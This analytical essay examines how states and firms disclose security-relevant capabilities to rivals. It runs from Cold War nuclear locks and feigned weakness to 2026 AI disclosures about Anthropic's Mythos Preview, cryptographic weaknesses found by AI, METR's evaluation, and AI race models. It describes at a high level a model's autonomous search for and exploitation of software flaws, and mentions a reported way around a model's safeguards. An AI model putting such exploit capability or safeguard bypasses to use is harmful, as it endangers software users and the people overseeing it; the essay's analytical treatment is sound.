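McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, similarly concludes that cooperation between nuclear rivals is more likely to last when neither government expects the other to gain an advantage from it, when both are thinking about the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. He gives nuclear safety and security agreements as good examples of the first condition, and advises officials to emphasise threats that both sides face. The three attempts at cooperation he studied in depth concerned aerial inspection, nuclear testing and the sharing of nuclear weapons within NATO, so they are only indirect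 evidence about safety devices. Sharing a safety device may be easier than any of these, because it doesn't require an agreement. The state that shares it also loses very little if the rival ignores it.

### The locks on American weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks mainly because of its weapons in Europe, many of which it had assigned to allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and Bundy worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". They stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks.

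In June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had set out four aims that the locks might serve, in order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop a mentally disturbed individual from firing a weapon
2. to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
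3. to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle
4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards partly achieved the first aim, and that the locks would probably achieve it fully. He also expected the locks to deter unauthorised use by troops. But the fourth aim needed further research, because someone with time and tools might bypass a lock unless the weapon destroyed itself first.

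The proposed equipment was fairly simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Bombs that could not easily take one would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Troops would keep the arming plugs for short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. The proposal had no device for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that presented a special problem because it was so small and so likely to be near the front.

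A commander at any level could hold the codes. In an emergency, Washington could release them to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the weapon's earlier readiness and remove the new protection. Wiesner expected installation to take until August 1964.

These details show how much the United States could reveal without helping an attacker. It could tell the Soviets that a weapon should require a code from higher command without revealing which American weapons lacked a lock or how to bypass one.

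### How Moscow learned about the locks

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how the United States let the Soviet Union learn about the locks between 1961 and 1963. The American press described the general idea. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American scientists could also raise the subject at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought Western and Soviet scientists together since 1957. A 1963 meeting in Chicago provided another channel.

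The channels had different strengths. A newspaper article could reach Soviet officials, but they might suspect it was wrong or planted by the government. McNaughton spoke for the Pentagon, so his speech showed that Washington took the problem seriously enough to discuss it in public. The scientists could answer questions, and their Soviet colleagues could take the idea home as a technical suggestion without admitting they had accepted advice from the Pentagon.

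Each of these disclosures also implied a weakness. A country that fits locks to its nuclear weapons must think that someone might otherwise use one without permission. McNaughton spoke six months after the installation programme began, so a careful Soviet listener could have worked out that many American weapons still had no lock.

This admission probably did the United States little harm. The fault did not make American retaliation less likely, so it gave the Soviets no reason to attack. The news may even have reassured them a little. According to McDonnell, they strongly opposed anything that would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb, and the locks would make it harder for any ally to use an American weapon on its own.

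Soviet forces later adopted coded locks of their own. Ding treats this as evidence that the disclosure worked, and the order of events fits, but it is less clear how much the Americans contributed. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want tight control over their officers, and Soviet engineers could have thought of a lock without help. The Americans may have given the Soviets the idea some years earlier than they would otherwise have had it, or made it easier for Soviet specialists to argue for it. To find out, a historian would need records of the Soviet decisions on the locks and the arguments behind them.

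### The objection inside the government

Some American officials objected that safer Soviet weapons might also be more dangerous in a crisis. Soviet leaders who feared that a local commander might fire without orders had a reason to store warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. If locks prevented unauthorized firing, those leaders might put more weapons on high alert, ready to fire within minutes.

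American experience gives this objection some support. Kennedy and Bundy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies because they worried about control, and the plan for locks removed their reason for waiting. The Soviets might have reasoned the same way.

The officials who favoured disclosure judged an unauthorised Soviet launch to be the greater danger. To illustrate this judgment with invented figures, suppose the chance of an unauthorised launch is one in 100,000 for each day that Soviet weapons are on high alert, and a lock cuts it to one in a million. The Soviets would then have to keep their weapons on alert ten times as long before the total danger of an unauthorised launch returned to its old level. The lock would reduce that danger if they doubled the time on alert, but increase it if they went from a few days a year to the whole year.

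The calculation leaves out the chance that Soviet leaders would order an attack, perhaps because of a false alarm. Locks do not prevent that, and keeping weapons on high alert makes it easier to attack quickly. But leaders who feel sure of their control may be less likely to authorize junior officers in advance to fire. Nobody in 1962 could have put reliable numbers on these effects. Still, Soviet leaders could raise their alert level in a crisis with or without locks, and in the worst crisis the United States would probably have preferred that the weapons on alert have locks.

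### When an idea is enough

Ding compares the Soviet case with three later ones, involving China in the 1990s, Pakistan, and Russia after 1994. He argues that the technology strongly affects what a state has to do to share it. In 1962, the most useful information was the idea that a weapon could require a code. The Soviet Union had plenty of engineers who could design a lock once they heard this.

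Later devices were much harder to copy from a description. Designers built them into the weapon's electronics, so that removing the lock would also disable the weapon. Some versions encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly. An engineer adding such a device to an existing warhead must know that warhead in detail, and much of the skill comes from experience that is hard to write down. The two sides' engineers therefore have to meet repeatedly and discuss real problems, which is awkward when each side wants to hide its warhead designs from the other.

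In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began to exchange visits, but the contacts ended amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. The United States did not give China its advanced locks. Chinese engineers would have known by then that such locks existed, so announcing this in a public speech would have told them nothing new. They needed detailed help, which the short and troubled relationship between the laboratories could not provide.

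After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had a more urgent reason to help Pakistan, because it feared that terrorists might get a nuclear weapon. It gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its nuclear sites, but withheld the coded locks. Pakistan also had reason to be wary of accepting them. The United States might have kept a way to disable the weapons, and any engineer who came to fit the locks could learn about the weapons.

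The United States also faced a legal obstacle. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it promised not "in any way to assist" countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make, acquire or gain control over nuclear weapons. Some experts think this rules out sharing technical information about warhead safety with a country like Pakistan. Others argue that a lock adds nothing to an existing arsenal, and that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of weapons, not to block safety measures. The treaty did not exist in 1962, and its restriction did not apply in the same way to China or Russia, which it recognises as nuclear powers.

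Cooperation with Russia went much further. American and Russian weapons scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Over years of contact, the engineers could learn which questions they were allowed to ask and how to discuss a safety device without describing the weapon around it. Ding considers such relationships essential for sharing complex safety technologies.

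Ding's explanation is persuasive, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of the technology's complexity from the effects of other differences between them. The only simple device is also the only one from the early Cold War. Russia in 1994 was short of money and unusually open to American help, while relations with China were getting worse and Pakistan faced the treaty problem. Political trust could explain much of the difference between Russia and the other two recent cases, although long contact between engineers may have created some of that trust. The United States was the sender in all four cases, and its secrecy rules and laboratories may not be typical.

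An official can still use the comparison before disclosing a safety measure, by asking whether the rival's engineers could reproduce the measure after a one-hour talk. If so, a speech or conference may be enough, and there is little reason to wait for better relations. Otherwise, the government needs to start technical contacts long before it has anything urgent to share. An AI laboratory could ask the same question before warning its competitors of a dangerous failure.

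### Pretending to be weak

An admission of weakness can be insincere. A strong state sometimes wants its rival to think it is weak, because an overconfident enemy may enter a war unprepared. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) models this problem mathematically. While bargaining, a strong state wants its rival to know its strength, since that brings better terms. If bargaining fails and they fight, it would rather the rival had underestimated it.

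In the model, state A demands a share of a prize worth 1. State B can accept or go to war, and if it goes to war it can pay extra to prepare. A is either weak or strong, and only A knows which. Suppose that B initially thinks the two equally likely, that war costs each side 0.05, and that preparing costs B another 0.12. These are A's chances of winning:

| | B is unprepared | B is prepared |
|---|---|---|
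| A is weak | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A is strong | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Preparing lowers A's chance by 0.2 if A is strong but by only 0.1 if A is weak, so it is worthwhile for B only against a strong A. B will therefore prepare only if it thinks the probability that A is strong is above 0.2.

A strong A can make a bold demand for 0.87, the most B would concede to an opponent it knew to be strong. B then knows that A is strong. It nearly always refuses and fights prepared, which leaves A with 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. B accepts about one time in twenty, which raises A's average to 0.66.

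A strong A can instead make the same modest demand of 0.47 as a weak A. B accepts half the time. Otherwise B fights unprepared, which makes war worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to A. The average is again 0.66, so A does equally well by pretending to be weak. In this equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, a strong A makes the modest demand a quarter of the time.

B cannot solve the problem by preparing whenever it hears a modest demand, because most modest demands come from weak states, and preparing against them wastes money. A weak A has no reason to copy the bold demand, since it would nearly always have to fight a prepared opponent, and its chance of winning would be one in five.

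Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that a strong state pretends to be weak less often when it would gain more from catching its rival unprepared. The rival can see how much it would lose by being caught, so it prepares even when it thinks a strong opponent is fairly unlikely. The strong state must then make a smaller demand to avoid alarming the rival, which makes pretending less attractive.

### China's hidden army

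Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. After Zhou Enlai's warning, American officials looked for the preparations that a serious threat would require. They saw no large Chinese force south of the Yalu River, which separates China from North Korea, no air-raid precautions in Beijing and no economic mobilisation. China had also not intervened when doing so made the most military sense, just after the American landing at Inchon in September.

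In late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, under camouflage rules so strict that officers could shoot a man who moved when aircraft were overhead. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, began an offensive that was supposed to end the war by Christmas, but a Chinese counterattack defeated it.

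The strategist Thomas Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because it brought "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues that China could not be sure deterrence would work. If it had shown its army and the Americans had come anyway, their aircraft could have attacked the troops before they reached the battlefield, and Washington could have sent a stronger force. China had also softened its demand at one point, saying that South Korean troops could enter the North as long as the Americans stayed out, which resembles the modest demand in the model.

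The model probably explains only part of what happened. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Security Studies, 2007) describes how many American officials dismissed increasingly ominous signals of Chinese intervention as bluff or thought they would not lead to open military action. Some kept their old assumptions even after the Chinese intervened. Officials who reasoned this way might have explained away a more visible army too. Slantchev also accepts that war may already have been unavoidable by November, in which case China gave up little by hiding its troops.

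### Why sincere admissions become harder to read

If strong states never pretended to be weak, B could conclude from a modest demand that A was weak. Because they sometimes do, B lowers its estimate that A is strong only from 0.5 to 0.2. A weak state may welcome this doubt while bargaining, since its rival will concede more to an opponent that might be strong. But the doubt is a problem when a weak state wants its rival to believe it is weak, for example because it needs help with a dangerous fault or wants to show that it is not planning an attack.

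A state that feigns weakness can also mislead itself about its rival's strength. A rival's confidence is normally some evidence that it has good forces, but it is weaker evidence when one's own deception has produced it. If China had convinced the Americans that its army in Korea was small, it could not infer their real strength from their apparent confidence. Both sides may then expect to win, and they will find out which of them is wrong only by fighting.

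Slantchev suggests that democracies find it harder to pretend, because public debate tends to reveal whether their leaders are willing to fight. If so, a rival has somewhat more reason to believe a democracy that admits it is reluctant to fight. This argument does not extend easily to admissions about military capabilities, because democracies can keep those capabilities secret too, as the United States did with its tracking of Soviet submarines.

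A government that wants a rival to believe it is weak therefore needs evidence that a strong state would not provide. It could let the rival's inspectors choose which missiles to examine, or pull troops back so far that they could not return in time for a surprise attack. Both steps have serious drawbacks, and the first may reveal faults that the rival can exploit. Sharing a safety device avoids most of these problems. Soviet engineers could see that a coded lock would be useful on their own missiles without believing that American officers were unreliable or trusting McNaughton's motives.

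## What disclosures of AI capabilities have done so far

Private companies made the main disclosures about American AI in 2026, whereas in 1962 the American government owned the nuclear locks and decided what Moscow would learn about them. The companies had customers, investors and their own government to consider, and may not have been trying to influence a rival state.

The largest of these disclosures concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, reason and produce computer code. Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software.

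### What Anthropic claimed and what it kept back

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft blog post about the model had already leaked through human error and a badly configured website. The deliberate disclosure on 7 April added evidence and a plan to what the leak had revealed.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, reports that the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (those unknown to a program's developers) in every major operating system and web browser.

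The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, cost less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the internet.

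Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. The test left out the browser's "sandbox", a barrier that limits the damage from a successful attack, so a success did not mean the attack could take over a real user's computer.

The total number of flaws is less certain. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious ones, but its outside experts had reviewed only 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and Anthropic assumed the rest would be similar.

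More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before other companies built similar models. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The company reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and it was adding about 150 more organisations.

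Anthropic wanted its disclosure to prompt countermeasures, which Cold War governments usually worried about when they revealed a weapon. A software flaw loses its value once someone repairs it, but the repair does not stop the model from finding other flaws. Anthropic could therefore disclose individual flaws without losing the capability, which makes the disclosure fairly safe by Green and Long's test.

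Releasing a repair may also make anyone who is slow to install it less safe than before. Carlini and colleagues found that the model could work out the original flaw from a published repair and write an attack without human help.

### Proof without the details

Anthropic recognised that outsiders could not check most of its claims, so it published cryptographic commitments for some of the hidden flaws. It ran each document describing a flaw or an attack through SHA-3, a public formula that produces a hash, or digital fingerprint. Nobody has a practical way to recover the document from its hash, so publishing the hash does not help an attacker.

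Once the developer has fixed the flaw, Anthropic can release the document. Anyone can then put it through the same formula and check whether the hash matches. Changing even one word would change the hash, so the company cannot substitute a more impressive flaw that it found later. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developer.

Anthropic published hashes of fifteen documents, including some on attacks against browsers, the Linux operating system and a smartphone's lock screen. As Carlini and colleagues admitted, a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could even be empty. Until a document is released, readers know only that Anthropic has committed itself to some document. After its release, they can confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that the model found the flaw without an expert's help. Fifteen documents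 also cannot show that there are thousands of flaws.

A dishonest company could publish many hashes and later release only the documents that turned out well. Anthropic's promise to release all fifteen documents guards against this, because anyone could see which were missing.

In April, the best public evidence of the model's abilities was the few flaws that developers had already repaired. The list of partners was also evidence, because Apple, Google and Microsoft have skilled security engineers who would soon have noticed if the model didn't work well.

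### Early opinion in China

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but people there followed the announcement closely. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions published by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter about China, found that few commentators loudly doubted the company's claims.

Most of the reactions were online opinion, some of it anonymous, so they are weak evidence about the government. A pseudonymous writer for the technology site GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision to describe the danger without releasing the model. Founder Park, a sister publication, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic charging companies for protection from hackers, because "collecting protection money makes money too". A security researcher using the name Wen'an said that if the claims were true, half the people in the field should jump into a river. He later said he was exaggerating, but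 he thought the model would let far less skilled people carry out attacks.

Chinese banks, energy companies and government offices use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that members of Glasswing could find and repair these flaws early, while Chinese companies had to manage alone. They are partly right. Chinese companies can also install repairs to open-source software, since these are public, but they get no advance warning, and installing repairs late has become more dangerous.

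### A refused request and a reported fear

After the announcement, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. The request came during a private, unofficial dialogue in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The New York Times broke the story, and Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises it. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House was alarmed.

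Americans inferred that Beijing had approved the request for access to the model. If they were right, Chinese officials took the claims about the model seriously enough to try to get it. But a sceptic might also have asked for access to test it.

In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year. On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes both developments. Tang's forecast shows that Mythos had become the standard for Chinese developers to match, but not that they worked any harder because of it, since they had been trying to catch up with American models for years.

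In early August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon, and resented being unable to use it for ordinary purposes. The officials were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Such sanctions would have had little effect on Anthropic because it does not operate in China.

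This report is the most direct evidence that the disclosure worried the Chinese government. But its sources are unnamed, and a government preparing for a summit might want its grievances to appear in the press.

### What Chinese officials said in public

Official statements were more general until September. In June Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main economic planning agency, said the country would explore international cooperation on overseeing AI. In July Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology must always remain under human control. Neither man mentions Mythos in the passages ChinaTalk quotes.

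Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was much more direct. In an article for the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen said that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws quickly, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

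Chen's article shows that the disclosure had reached the top of the Chinese security service. It is weaker evidence of what he believed, because a security minister may gain money and authority by describing a serious threat. Still, he publicly admitted that American models were a danger to China, when he could have dismissed them as hype.

Other Chinese statements that month concerned different disputes. By 10 September the foreign ministry had rejected American accusations that six Chinese companies were copying American models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times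 called it a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

### The September dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi planned to discuss AI at a summit on 24 September. Afterwards, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

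Mythos may have contributed to this result, but the evidence does not establish that it did. The Bloomberg report suggests that Chinese officials were thinking about the model as they prepared. But the two governments were also arguing about chips, distillation and sanctions, and Washington was worried about strong new Chinese models. The leaders had already discussed limits on AI in May, but that was a month after the Mythos announcement, so the timing does not rule out an influence.

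Mythos was probably one of several reasons for the two governments to talk. To judge whether it made a difference, a historian would need to know what each government wanted from the summit before April and what Chinese officials told Xi about the model. An agreement to hold a dialogue is a modest change in behaviour, and it does not show that either side has decided to restrain its own cyber operations or AI development.

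### Who else was listening

Unlike Gilpatric, whose speech the president had approved, Anthropic could not speak for the American government. By August the government had banned federal agencies from using the company's tools, and Anthropic was fighting the ban in court. Chinese officials still had reason to see Mythos as a potential American weapon, because Washington might use its legal powers over the company.

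The US government did use such powers in June, though for a different purpose. It cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest model after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards. According to a source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. ChinaTalk says fear of what Mythos could do led the White House to in effect require approval for the most advanced models. If so, Anthropic's own government changed its behaviour more visibly than any other.

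The disclosure also advertised a product. Anthropic gave Glasswing members $100 million in free use and then planned to charge much more than it had for its previous best model. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk saw the announcement partly as a statement about pricing power. Investors were another audience, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that customers might avoid depending on either company if the government could suddenly withdraw that company's models.

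These audiences gave Anthropic a commercial reason to exaggerate, but a large exaggeration would have been hard to sustain because its partners could use Mythos on their own software. Khrushchev, who had a political reason to exaggerate his missile force, never had to let foreign engineers test it.

The stated purpose of Anthropic's documents about Mythos was to give defenders a head start. None of them presents deterring China as an aim. An analyst who judges the announcement by its effect on Beijing may be measuring something Anthropic never intended.

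### The cryptography warning

The American government was much more closely involved in the next major disclosure. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. It called this "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. That day, the NSA and two other federal bodies also said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

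The two statements may be compatible. The NSA also warned that hostile states were collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告：构成“重大威胁”* (2026). Messages that must stay secret for twenty years can be at risk today even if nobody can read them yet. But officials did not explain this clearly, so outsiders had to guess how worried they were.

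On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers.

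The companies restricted access to the findings and did not name the affected algorithms. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The dates might have helped a rival estimate how long a similar search would take.

When the United States revealed stealth aircraft, it hid how they worked partly to make defences against them harder to build. In the December 2026 disclosure, a defence against the attack already existed, and anyone could adopt it without knowing how the attack worked. The companies and the government could therefore warn every user while giving attackers relatively little help. But they also told rival researchers that an attack existed and which standards it did not affect, which narrows the search.

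The warning may also have harmed American intelligence gathering. If the NSA could have used the weaknesses to read foreign messages, it would gradually lose that ability as other governments replaced their cryptography, which takes years.

### Why outsiders might believe it

In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. This was safe because, as *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains, the result did not affect any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such an attack is very easy to check. Anthropic can hand over the code, and anyone can see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is harder to confirm.

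The December statement contained no comparable proof, so readers had to judge it by who was making the claim and what they were doing about it. Both companies had moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change they would have had little reason to rush if they thought the weaknesses were trivial. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after an American briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. Beijing does not see a close American ally as neutral, but British experts would damage their own reputation by endorsing a false result.

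Investors reacted before they knew which algorithms were weak. Bitcoin, a digital currency that depends on cryptography, fell to nearly a two-year low after the first warnings, according to Phoenix's (凤凰网) report of 3 December, *“尽快、加速”，深夜紧急联合声明，硅谷巨头罕见同时拉响警报* (2026). On the day of the joint statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement did not make clear whether the weaknesses affected the kind of mathematics that bitcoin uses.

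Phoenix's report drew on Reuters and remarks by American executives and quoted no Chinese official. Readers can infer little from early official silence, because a government would have good reason to say nothing whether it was rushing to replace its own cryptography or hoping to exploit weaknesses in someone else's.

### An inspector who keeps secrets

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave evaluators at METR, an American nonprofit, access similar to an employee's so that they could check a different claim, about how fast its models were improving. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

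METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI in research. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. On one broad index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

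METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. But their agreement allowed METR to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they cannot judge it for themselves.

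The arrangement produced at least one useful correction. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR could see the difference because it had both versions, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so disagreeing with it in public makes METR easier to trust.

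METR's method can support a claim that no single document could prove, such as an overall rate of progress, but the public has to trust the evaluator indefinitely. Anthropic has promised to release the documents behind its hashes, whereas nobody has set a date for releasing the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A Chinese official would also have less reason than an American reader to trust an American nonprofit, and might wonder whether the missing evidence pointed to a much faster rate. The published figure could still influence Chinese planning, because developers there can learn from it that a leading competitor is getting substantial help from its own models.

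## What further disclosure of AI capabilities would do

The announcements about Mythos and cryptography described what a few American models could do, and neither was openly meant to influence a rival government. A government or laboratory that wanted to change a rival's behaviour could disclose a lead in capability, limits on what its systems can or will do, or evidence that its systems are hard to control.

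| Disclosure | Belief it should change | Response hoped for | Response feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead in capability | That the rival is level or ahead | The rival drops a demand or gives up the race | It copies the advance, rushes to catch up, or attacks |
| Limits or restraint | That the discloser's AI will soon leave the rival defenceless | The rival feels safe enough to slow down | It disbelieves the disclosure, or uses the pause to overtake |
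| Evidence that systems are hard to control | That whoever wins the race can safely use what it has built | The rival spends more on safety and accepts joint limits | It suspects a trick, or exploits the weakness |

A rival may not care whether a company or a government makes the disclosure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

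### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the paper examines what happens when the teams know each other's strength.

Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

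Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and *e* is 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, so the chance of disaster is zero and each team has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 0.55, but its AI would then work only nine times in ten. Cutting safety would therefore be worth about 0.49 to the team, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets from full safety.

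If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, so if it wins there is a 1/4 chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the gap between them matters most. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.2. If the leader still chose a safety level of 0.75, its score would be 0.75, and the laggard could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.45. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The laggard could match that only by taking no precautions. Knowing how close they are raises the chance of disaster from 0.25 to 0.7.

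But if the laggard's capability is only 0.4, the leader can choose full safety and still win with a score of 0.5, so disclosure removes the danger entirely. Close races are more common with these numbers, because three quarters of all pairs are less than 1 apart, and the average chance of disaster is 5/12.

The order can change if the teams dislike each other less and skill matters less than cutting corners. The second row of the table uses the same formulas with µ and *e* both set to 0.5.

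| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors emphasised that more information tends to increase the danger. This is true in both rows if the starting point is complete ignorance. But a government deciding on disclosure usually knows something about its own laboratories, so it should compare the last two columns, where whether more information increases the danger depends on the assumptions.

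### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that set-up but allows for luck in research. If a state's score is ahead by *L*, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mL*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and almost 100% when *m* is 60. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

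They found that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. The effect of public knowledge also depends on *m*. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When luck matters a lot, two rivals who learn that they are close have less reason to cut corners, because doing so might not change who wins.

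In both studies, hostility makes a race more dangerous, complete ignorance is the safest condition, and public knowledge is especially risky between bitter rivals when a tiny lead is enough to win. The assumption about luck explains why Emery-Xu and colleagues are more favourable to openness. In an extension of their model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. Both states then take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This may be closer to AI, where several laboratories run risky experiments at the same time.

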